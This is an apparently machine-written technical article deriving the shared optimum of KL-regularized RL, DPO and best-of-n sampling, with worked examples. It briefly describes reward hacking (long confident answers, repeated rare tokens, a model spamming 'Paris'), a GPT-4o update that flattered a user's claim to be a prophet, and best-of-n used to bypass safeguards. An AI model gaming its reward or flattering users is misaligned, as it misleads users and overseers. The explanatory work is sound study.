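# The shared optimal policy of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, direct preference optimization and best-of-n sampling

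## The three methods and the terms needed to compare them

A pretrained language model continues text in the style of its training data, whether or not the continuation is useful, honest or safe. Developers turn it into an assistant partly by having people or other AI models compare pairs of answers, then using those judgments to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Three methods are common. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains the model to produce answers that a second model scores highly, while keeping it close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the model directly on the comparisons. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers from it and keeps the one with the highest score.

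The three methods use very different procedures, but their mathematical target is nearly the same: the original model with its probabilities shifted towards high-scoring answers. Some people who work on AI safety have inferred from this that there is no general reason to think one method is more dangerous than another.

### Responses, comparisons and rewards

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on training language models. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the model as a probability distribution over complete sequences, which is the convenient view here. Given a prompt x, the model assigns each possible response y a probability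 π(y | x), and these probabilities sum to 1. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a policy. The reference model, π_ref, is the policy before preference training starts, usually a pretrained model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers.

Preference data consist mostly of comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other attributes the color to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". Most pairs are less clear-cut. Korbak and colleagues cite annotator agreement rates of 68% in an early summarization project and 72% in OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), so any account of such data must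 allow for chance.

The usual account is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a reward, a number r(x, y), and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If their rewards are 2 and 1, the first is preferred 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 raises this to 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so comparisons determine the rewards only up to an additive constant for each prompt. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that the standard form assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, although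 real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

A reward model is a neural network trained on the comparisons to estimate r. Developers commonly copy the language model, replace its last layer with one that returns a single number, and train the result to maximize the probability of the annotators' choices under Bradley–Terry.

The resulting score is a proxy reward. The gold reward is what the developers want, such as true and helpful answers, and a high proxy reward doesn't guarantee a high gold reward. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens that a model repeats because they raise the score. When the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls, researchers call it overoptimization or reward hacking. Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on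 its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model does get better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy was the wrong thing to maximize.

### Measuring the distance from the reference model

All three methods move away from the reference model, and the standard measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take a response drawn from the new policy, compute the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability, and average over many draws:

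KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses a model with two possible outputs, which also serves as an example here. The reference model produces each output with probability ½, and one output is better than the other. If a method raises the probability of the better output to ¾, the divergence is ¾ × log(¾ ÷ ½) + ¼ × log(¼ ÷ ½) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats. If the policy always gives the better output, the divergence reaches its maximum of log 2 = 0.693 nats.

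The KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, because it depends on the order of the two distributions. Averaging over draws from the reference model instead gives 0.144 nats for the same pair. The order used here penalizes a policy for giving probability to responses that the reference model would hardly ever produce, and the divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that the reference model would never produce.

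### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

KL-regularized reinforcement learning starts from a set of prompts, a reward model and the reference model. It looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the number β sets the price of moving away. In the two-output model, let the better output have reward 1 and the other reward 0, and let β be 1. The reference model scores 0.5. The policy that favours the better output with probability ¾ scores 0.75 − 0.131 = 0.619. The policy that always gives the better output earns the full reward and still ends up lower, at 1 − 0.693 = 0.307.

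A real language model has too many possible responses to list, so training uses sampled responses. The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training program subtracts β times the log-ratio from each score. An algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the weights to make responses with high adjusted scores more likely, while limiting the size of each step. The loop repeats with the updated policy. Training produces a new set of weights, and the trained model answers each prompt with a single draw.

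The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the original model for two reasons. First, the reward model is only accurate near the kind of text it learned from, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Second, the penalty preserves variety. Without it, the best possible policy puts all its probability on whichever response scores highest. The forum version of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives the example of a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". The model collapsed into repeating the word as often as possible, even though one mention would have earned the same reward. Some readers of the forum version saw closeness to the original model as valuable in itself. Others thought it a practical device, and argued that developers who want variety should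 include variety in the reward.

Natasha Jaques and colleagues used the KL penalty on sequence models in 2017. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI combined it with human comparisons of text, adjusting β during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value. InstructGPT used the same basic recipe with PPO. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that developers now tend to use a small fixed β, or no penalty at all when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. The recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models from 2026, omit the penalty. In TMax, a 2026 recipe for training agents to work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0.

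### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in May 2023 to avoid both the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. It needs a fixed set of comparisons, the reference model and a value of β. For each comparison, the training program computes the probability of each response under the policy being trained and under the reference model. The policy's implicit reward for a response is β times the log-ratio of these two probabilities. The program uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the two responses' implicit rewards into a probability for the annotator's actual choice. It then adjusts the policy's weights to increase that probability, which raises the implicit reward of the preferred response relative to that of the other. The program makes larger corrections for pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly.

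If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other, the implicit rewards are 0.069 and −0.069. The gap between them gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 53%. Raising that probability to 73% requires an implicit reward gap of 1, which means the odds between the two responses would have to shift by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In this sense, a small β lets a policy move far from the reference policy.

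DPO and reinforcement learning both produce new weights, but only reinforcement learning has the model generate responses during training. Ideally, the responses compared in DPO come from the reference model, but Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from elsewhere.

People took a few months to find workable settings for DPO, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists well-known models that used DPO or a variant, from Zephyr-β in October 2023 to Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B. By 2026, excitement had shifted to reinforcement learning and tool use. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert describes DPO as one of several interchangeable optimizers that developers apply over many rounds of feedback.

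### Best-of-n sampling

Given a prompt, best-of-n sampling draws n independent responses from the reference model, scores them with a reward model and shows the user the one with the highest score. The reference model's weights do not change. In the two-output model with n = 2, the better output fails to appear only if both draws miss it, which happens a quarter of the time. Best-of-2 therefore gives the better output with probability ¾, which is the policy used above as an example of a KL divergence of 0.131 nats. Increasing n moves the policy further from the reference model, much as decreasing β does. The extra computation comes at inference, where every answer requires n generations.

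Best-of-n sampling appeared in OpenAI's work on summarization in 2020 and on web-assisted question answering in 2021. Beirami and colleagues list later uses, including as a baseline for research on using more computation per answer and as a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Developers also train models on the selected answers, as Meta did for Llama 2. Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, calls this family of methods one of the most widely used and least documented in the field. Unlike plain best-of-n, training on the selected answers changes the model's weights and introduces training errors.

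### The target and the trained policy

The target of a method is the policy it would produce with unlimited data and computation, and with a model flexible enough to represent that policy. The trained policy is the one an actual run produces after a limited number of comparisons and update steps. Liu and colleagues make this distinction for reinforcement learning, where the penalized objective defines the target and PPO is a practical way to approximate it. Korbak and colleagues use it to separate two kinds of failure. If the reward is bad, the target is bad too, and a better optimizer only brings the trained policy closer to it. Even when the target is good, a bad optimizer can fail to reach it.

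Best-of-n doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because it has no training run that could miss its target. Once the reward model and n are fixed, every answer is an exact draw from the best-of-n distribution. The open question is how far that distribution is from the target of the other two methods.

Unlimited data would not make the proxy match the gold reward either. If annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, unlimited comparisons recover the reward behind their choices, including the annotators' weaknesses. Lambert gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model warmly endorsed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Preference data from annotators who favour support over accuracy can reinforce such behaviour, and more data of the same kind would not correct it.

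For the same reference model, reward and β, KL-regularized reinforcement learning and DPO have the same target, the tilted distribution. It multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. For DPO, this requires preferences that follow Bradley–Terry and data that cover the relevant responses. Best-of-n reweights the reference model differently, but the result is generally close to the tilted distribution. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) places best-of-n and the tilted distribution in one family of reweightings and shows that best-of-n is close to the best possible trade-off between beating the reference model's answers and staying near that model. The shared target does not apply to runs with β = 0, because the objective then has no penalty to hold the policy to a tilted version of the reference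 model.

The inference about safety came up on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research. In the comments on *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, Buck (2022) argued from the tilted distribution that there is no particular reason to expect worse overoptimization from reinforcement learning than from best-of-n at the same level of reward. Extended to all three methods, the argument is that if they have the same target, any difference in safety must arise on the way to it, from finite samples, optimization dynamics, off-policy data (responses written by another model), or approximation error.

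## The optimum of reward maximization with a KL penalty

For KL-regularized reinforcement learning, a few lines of algebra show that the tilted distribution scores higher on the penalized objective than any other policy, and by how much.

### The derivation

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective value of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

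where both sums run over all possible responses y. A reward r(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), so the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

This would be a KL divergence multiplied by −β if the denominators summed to 1 over the responses. Instead they sum to

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Dividing each denominator by Z gives a proper probability distribution, the tilted distribution:

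π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Writing the denominator as Z π*(y) and taking log Z out of the sum leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second contains KL(π ‖ π*), which is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise. This follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, which is an equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*(y)/π(y) and averaging over draws from π shows that −KL(π ‖ π*) is at most zero. So π* is the only maximizer, with objective value β log Z, and every other policy falls short of that value by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*).

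*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the result from a more general identity and traces its history. Physicists know π* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Bert Kappen (2005) and Emanuel Todorov (2007) found the same form in control theory, and researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Andrew Liu, 2026) uses a version for agents that act over many steps. In that version, the shortfall is β times the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole sequences of states and actions, with later steps discounted.

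Training averages the objective over many prompts. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that maximizing this average splits into a separate problem for each prompt, so the policy that solves all of them maximizes the average.

The formula also works in reverse, so any policy π that gives every response some probability is the optimum for the reward β log(π/π_ref). DPO relies on this inversion, as does *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), which trains models on programs that pass different sets of tests.

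### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model strongly favours A, which has the lowest reward, and rarely produces C, which has the highest. With β = 1, the calculation is:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.680 | 0.389 |
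| C | 0.05 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.369 | 0.211 |

The products sum to Z = 1.749, and dividing by Z gives the last column. The average reward rises from 0.350 under the reference model to 0.811 under the optimum, at a KL divergence of 0.252 nats. The objective value is therefore 0.811 − 0.252 = 0.559, which equals log 1.749, the value derived for the optimum. The reference model has no KL penalty, so its objective value is 0.350. A policy that always answers C earns a reward of 2, but its KL penalty is log 20 = 2.996, so its objective value is −0.996.

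C has the highest reward but is still the least likely of the three under the optimal policy. The tilt multiplies the odds between two responses by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β, so the final odds also depend on the odds under the reference policy. There, C is 14 times less likely than A. The reward difference of 2 multiplies C's odds against A by e², or about 7.4, which makes C about half as likely as A.

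These odds depend only on reward differences, so adding the same constant to all three rewards leaves the optimum unchanged. It therefore doesn't matter here that comparisons cannot determine this constant. A response gains probability if its reward is above β log Z, which is 0.559 in the example, and loses probability if its reward is below that.

### What the result assumes

The derivation requires β to be above zero, since it divides by β. It also requires Z to be finite. Dymetman notes that Z is finite if the set of responses is finite or the rewards have an upper limit.

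*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a case where Z is infinite for every β. The reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. The paper's construction picks a high t and raises the probability of rewards above it to c/t for some constant c. This adds roughly c to the average reward, but the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows, because extreme rewards are not so rare under a heavy-tailed reference distribution. The objective therefore has no maximum, and no policy is optimal.

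Language models have a limit on the length of their responses, so the set of possible responses is finite, and so is Z. Kwa and colleagues argue that a reward with a finite range can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters. They found no sign of this in Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, which gave roughly normally distributed rewards to 16,000 responses generated by Llama 7B-chat. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high rewards. A policy that gave the highest-reward string they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

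The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses that gives zero probability to those the reference model never produces. Real policies come from a neural network with a fixed architecture and shared weights, and Korbak and colleagues warn that such a network may not be able to represent π*. The identity is still useful in that case, because the best policy within any restricted class is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*), as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows.

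### Large and small penalties

Changing β in the example moves the optimum along a path from the reference model to the single best response.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.675 | 0.266 | 0.059 | 0.384 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.561 | 0.330 | 0.109 | 0.548 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.811 | 0.252 |
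| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.385 | 1.106 |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 1.908 | 2.535 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.996 |

When β is large, every factor exp(r/β) is close to 1 and the optimum barely differs from the reference model. If V is the variance of the reward under the reference model, the gain in average reward is then about V/β and the KL divergence is about V/(2β²). The gain is therefore roughly √(2V × KL). In the example V is 0.3275, and at β = 10 the approximation gives a gain of 0.034, which matches the table.

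Yuntao Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that average reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, a regularity that Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained. The formula gives such a relation for optima near the reference model, but it doesn't explain why a whole training run should follow the same curve, since the run passes through policies that are not optimal.

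As β approaches zero, the probability of the response with the highest reward approaches one. Dymetman shows that responses tied for the highest reward keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. If B also had a reward of 2, its probability would approach 0.25/0.30, or five sixths, and C's would approach one sixth. Such ties are common when a program marks each answer right or wrong.

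### Collapse without the penalty

Setting β to exactly zero is different from letting it approach zero. At zero, the objective is just the average reward. In the example, moving probability from A or B to C always raises it, so the optimal policy always answers C. If B and C both had a reward of 2, every split between them would score the same, including a policy that always answers B, because without the KL penalty nothing in the objective favours the reference model's proportions.

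Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse is separate from two familiar problems in reinforcement learning, poor exploration and faulty rewards. An algorithm that tried every possible response would find the same optimum, and even a perfect reward has a maximum. A real training run may stop long before it reaches the optimum, which matters for the recipes that drop the KL penalty.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that maximizing average reward pushes the policy to collapse and that the KL penalty merely opposes this push, so developers have to tune it carefully. The three-response example fits this description, since C already has 91% of the probability at β = 0.25, with the penalty still present. The paper instead proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads to probabilities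 proportional to the rewards. That would give B one third and C two thirds. A KL penalty could then be used only to keep the policy near the reference model.

### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for π* as an application of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule updates beliefs after an observation by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Here the hypotheses are the possible responses, and the observation is that the response is good. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior.

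Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example keeps the likelihoods from exceeding 1 without changing the optimum. The likelihoods of A, B and C become 0.135, 0.368 and 1. If a judge approved each response with that probability, 23.7% of the reference model's answers would be approved, and the approved answers would be A, B and C in the proportions 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211. A developer could therefore sample from π* without training by drawing answers from the reference model until the judge approves one, which would take 4.2 draws on average. Halving β squares each likelihood, which is equivalent to requiring approval from two independent judges.

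On this view, KL-regularized reinforcement learning is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by finding the member of a family of distributions that is closest to it in KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues argue that variational inference explains the method's success better than reward maximization does. Maximizing reward alone leads to collapse. Generative Distributional Control minimizes the divergence in the other direction, KL(π* ‖ π). It is not equivalent to reinforcement learning but gets comparable results.

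The Bayesian reading also suggests other targets. If a dialogue system must never curse, its developers can remove every response that contains a curse word and keep the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. But the reading doesn't change the optimum. Nobody observes the approval on which the posterior depends, and developers still have to choose β, which sets the strength of this imagined evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing such settings.

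The match with Bayes' rule is exact for plain text generation, where the model's choice of a token fully determines what comes next. Liu explains that the match fails when chance also affects what comes next. Suppose β is 1 and an agent initially chooses with equal probability between a sure reward of 1 and a coin flip that gives a reward of 2 or 0. Both options have an average reward of 1, so the KL-regularized optimum leaves them at 50% each. Strict conditioning on a good outcome would raise the probability of choosing the coin flip to 61%. It would also treat the coin as landing on the winning side 88% of the time, even though the agent can't control the coin. The KL-regularized optimum is the closest approximation to the posterior that keeps the coin's true odds.

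### Whether one wants a distribution at all

Korbak and colleagues claim that a language model should not always give the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect. Paul Christiano, lead author of a 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human preferences, disagreed in the forum discussion of their work. He argued that in practice one should often aim for a deterministic policy, because the model should pick the output that looks best given its beliefs.

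Christiano was among the readers who wanted any variety in the answers to come from the reward. For instance, when a developer samples several answers and combines them, the reward could go to an answer that solves the problem when the earlier attempts failed. He valued the KL penalty mostly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

In the example, the optimal policy with β = 1 gives users the worst answer 40% of the time. That is hard to defend if the rewards are right and each user sees one answer. But if the reward model has overrated C and it is really a bad answer, a policy that always gives C gives every user a bad answer, while the optimal policy gives C to about one in five.

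Another participant wanted to stay close to existing text because people may never be able to give good enough feedback on complex questions such as whether a model is telling the truth. Korbak and colleagues concede that a translation or a summary may call for a single best output, but reply that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and that the single most probable output is often poor. Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust the reward. Christiano objects to π* as a goal, which does not affect the proof that π* maximizes the penalized objective.

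### A penalty and a budget give the same optima

Instead of penalizing KL divergence, a developer can set a limit Δ on it and maximize average reward within that limit. The solution is again a tilted distribution. Let π* be the optimum for some β, and let Δ be its KL divergence from the reference model. No policy has a higher penalized objective than π*, so any policy with a higher average reward must have a KL divergence above Δ. Therefore, π* has the highest average reward within the limit. It is the only policy that does, because another would tie with it on the penalized objective, which has a single maximizer.

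As β falls, the KL divergence of the optimum rises steadily. In the example it takes every value between 0 and 2.996 nats, so each budget in that range corresponds to one value of β, and a budget of 0.252 corresponds to β = 1. Raising the budget above 2.996 doesn't increase the reward, since C already has all the probability. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove the result in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* with a Lagrange multiplier, which plays the role of β. They set the budget separately for each prompt. Using one β for all prompts is equivalent to limiting the average KL divergence, so the optimum can diverge more on prompts where doing so increases the reward more.

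OpenAI's early runs in effect worked with a budget, since they adjusted β to hold the divergence near a chosen value. According to Lambert, the training program calculated the fraction by which the KL divergence was above or below its target, capped this at 20%, and changed β by a tenth of the result. For example, a divergence 10% above the target raised β by 1%.

Developers can also stop training once the KL divergence reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this as an implicit form of regularization, but expresses doubt that the exact result carries over to it. That doubt is reasonable because a run that stops at the threshold may not have found the best policy at that divergence. For example, a policy with probabilities 0.37, 0.58 and 0.05 for A, B and C is also 0.252 nats from the reference model. It shifts probability from A to B and leaves C unchanged,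 and its average reward is only 0.68, compared with 0.811 for the optimum.

### Policies that do almost as well

Yang and colleagues also show that a policy which comes close to the optimal reward within the same budget must resemble the optimum. Let π* have KL divergence Δ from the reference model, and let α = 1/β be the strength of its tilt. Suppose another policy π stays within the budget, so that KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ Δ, and has an average reward at most ε below that of π*. Then

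KL(π ‖ π*) ≤ αε.

The proof uses the shortfall from the derivation, β KL(π ‖ π*) = J(π*) − J(π). Writing out both objective values gives

β KL(π ‖ π*) = [average reward of π* − average reward of π] − β[Δ − KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

The first bracket is at most ε. The second is nonnegative because π is within the budget, so subtracting it cannot increase the total. Dividing by β gives the lemma.

The policy with probabilities 0.37, 0.58 and 0.05 falls short of the optimum's expected reward by ε = 0.131, and its KL divergence from the optimum is also 0.131 nats. The bound is exact here because this policy uses the whole KL budget and β is 1. A policy with the same reward that used less of the budget would be closer to π*.

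A small KL divergence between two policies limits how much their behaviour can differ. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities they give to any set of responses differ by at most √(KL/2). At 0.01 nats, the frequency of any kind of answer can differ by at most about 7 percentage points. The guarantee weakens as the tilt gets stronger. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.05 still allows a divergence of half a nat, which limits the difference only to 50 percentage points.

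The lemma also depends on the budget, because a policy can match the optimum's reward and still differ from the optimum. For example, a policy that answers A with probability 0.5945 and C with probability 0.4055, and never answers B, has the same average reward as the optimum, 0.811. But it is 0.752 nats from the reference model, about three times the budget, and 0.500 nats from the optimum. It answers C nearly twice as often as π* does.

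## Direct preference optimization and its optimum

DPO inverts the formula for the tilted distribution, which gives a reward for which the current policy is optimal. It adjusts the policy until that reward fits the annotators' choices.

### From the tilted distribution to the loss

Take the logarithm of π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), multiply by β and rearrange:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

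The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second is hard to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, but it is the same for every response. In the three-response example, β is 1 and log Z is 0.559. Subtracting 0.559 from the true rewards of A, B and C, which are 0, 1 and 2, gives their implicit rewards under the optimum, −0.559, 0.441 and 1.441.

In the reward difference that Bradley–Terry uses, β log Z(x) cancels:

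P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x))).

For B against A this gives σ(0.441 + 0.559) = σ(1) = 0.731, the same figure as the true rewards give.

DPO puts the policy being trained in the place of the unknown π* and maximizes the probability of the recorded choices. With y_w for the preferred response in a comparison and y_l for the other, the loss is

L(π) = −average over comparisons of log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))).

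Developers train reward models with the same loss, using the network's score in place of the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that Z(x) also cancels under the Plackett–Luce model, which generalizes Bradley–Terry to rankings of several responses.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can express any reward in the form β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt, provided β is above zero and the reference model gives every response some probability. Exactly one choice of constants puts a given reward in this form, and the shifted reward r then makes π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) sum to 1 over the responses to each prompt.

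### Why the minimum is the tilted distribution

So far, π* reproduces the annotators' probabilities. It remains to show that no other policy has a loss as low.

Consider one pair of responses. Let p be the true probability that y₁ beats y₂, and let g be the difference between their implicit rewards. With unlimited data, y₁ wins a share p of the comparisons, so the average loss on this pair is

ℓ(g) = −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g).

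The derivative of the loss with respect to g is σ(g) − p. The loss falls while σ(g) is below p and rises once σ(g) is above p, so its only minimum is where σ(g) = p. At that minimum, g equals log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the preference. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state this as a lemma and credit it to the standard theory of logistic classification.

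Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that y₁ is preferred to y₂ are r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), and the implicit rewards of π* differ by exactly this amount for every pair. π* therefore minimizes the loss on every pair, so no policy can have a lower total loss. Any policy with the same total loss must have the same implicit reward differences as π*, so its implicit reward is r plus a constant that depends only on x. Its probabilities must sum to 1, so the constant is −β log Z(x) and the policy is π*.

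The data need not contain every pair, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the responses. Suppose annotators compare only A with B and B with C, and prefer B to A 73.1% of the time and C to B equally often. Both log-odds are 1, so with β = 1 the optimum multiplies the reference odds by e in each pair. The odds of B against A rise from 0.357 to 0.971, and those of C against B from 0.2 to 0.544. Scaled to sum to 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211. These are also the optimal probabilities for reinforcement learning, calculated here without using the rewards or Z.

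The comparisons that A wins keep the policy from favoring B too strongly. On the pair of A and B, the loss is log 2 = 0.693 for the reference model and 0.582 at the optimum. A policy with an implicit reward gap of 3 in favor of B has a loss of 0.855, which is higher than the reference model's.

In *FestDPO*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested DPO under conditions close to these ideal ones. They used four image-style generators that produce a sample in a few passes, on a one-dimensional problem with a known reward. They drew pairs from each generator, labelled them using the Bradley–Terry formula, and trained on the labels with a version of DPO that estimates probabilities from samples. All four generators ended about 0.003 nats from the tilted distribution, closely matching the prediction, although a one-dimensional problem is very different from text generation.

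### What the proof needs

For direct preference optimization to have the same optimum, π*, as KL-regularized reinforcement learning, the preference comparisons must follow the Bradley–Terry model and cover the responses, and the policy must be able to represent π*. The reinforcement learning run must also use the same β and the reward underlying those preferences.

Bradley–Terry requires consistent log-odds as well as a consistent ranking. The log-odds of each preference equal a difference in rewards, so if B beats A and C beats B with log-odds of 1 each, C must beat A with log-odds of 2, or 88.1% of the time. If C beats A only 73.1% of the time, the ranking is still C, B, A, but no reward function fits all three preferences. Wills and colleagues measure such failures with the triangle-curl, which they compute by adding the log-odds around a triangle of responses, squaring the sum and averaging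 over triangles. It is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry holds. Otherwise, as long as the log-odds are bounded, some excess loss proportional to the triangle-curl remains, however flexible the policy.

Even when Bradley–Terry fails, DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum if the reward model is fitted to the same comparisons and its loss has a finite minimizer, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. This is because the loss of any reward equals the DPO loss of its tilted distribution, so tilting by the best-fitting reward gives the best policy. In the example with three win rates of 73.1% and equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting rewards are about 0, 0.685 and 1.370. The optimum for both methods then has probabilities of 0.503, 0.356 and 0.141, which misdescribes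 the annotators in the same way. However, the optimum now depends on how often each pair appears in the data, which makes no difference under Bradley–Terry.

The coverage condition is hard to meet. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) note that the guarantees for DPO need data covering the responses of every candidate policy, whereas their own method needs coverage of only one. Realizability fails if the network is too small to represent π*, and DPO and reinforcement learning may then reach different approximations of it. Data is also limited in practice, and the two methods can differ in how many comparisons they need.

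The last two conditions are easy to overlook because DPO has no separate reward for a developer to scale. The comparisons set its reward scale, on which a gap of 1 always means a 73.1% win rate. A reinforcement learning program can rescale its rewards, which changes the optimum if β stays fixed, because the optimum depends on the ratio of reward to β. In the three-response example, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.572 under the reference model, so dividing the rewards by their standard deviation while leaving β at 1 has the same effect as lowering β to 0.572. If the reward comes from another source, such as a program that checks answers, the target is a different tilted distribution, and there is no reason to expect DPO to reach it.

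### Preferences that are certain

If B beats A every time, then p = 1 and the loss on the pair is −log σ(g). This loss falls towards zero as g grows but never reaches it, so there is no finite optimum. For example, the loss is 0.049 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. As g goes to infinity, the probability of A relative to B goes to zero for any value of β.

With β = 10, the KL-regularized optimum in the example gives A a probability of 0.675. If B always beats A, and C still beats B 73.1% of the time, the DPO loss at the same β drives A's probability to 0 and leaves B with 0.819 and C with 0.181. The penalty still keeps B and C near their reference proportions, but it no longer limits how far A's probability falls.

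Reinforcement learning on the exact Bradley–Terry reward would have the same problem, since a response that is always preferred to another must have an infinitely higher reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds scale. Raising a win rate from 50% to 73.1% adds 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.63%. Tiny differences in win rate near 100% change the reward as much as large differences near 50%, and at 100% the reward gap outweighs any KL penalty.

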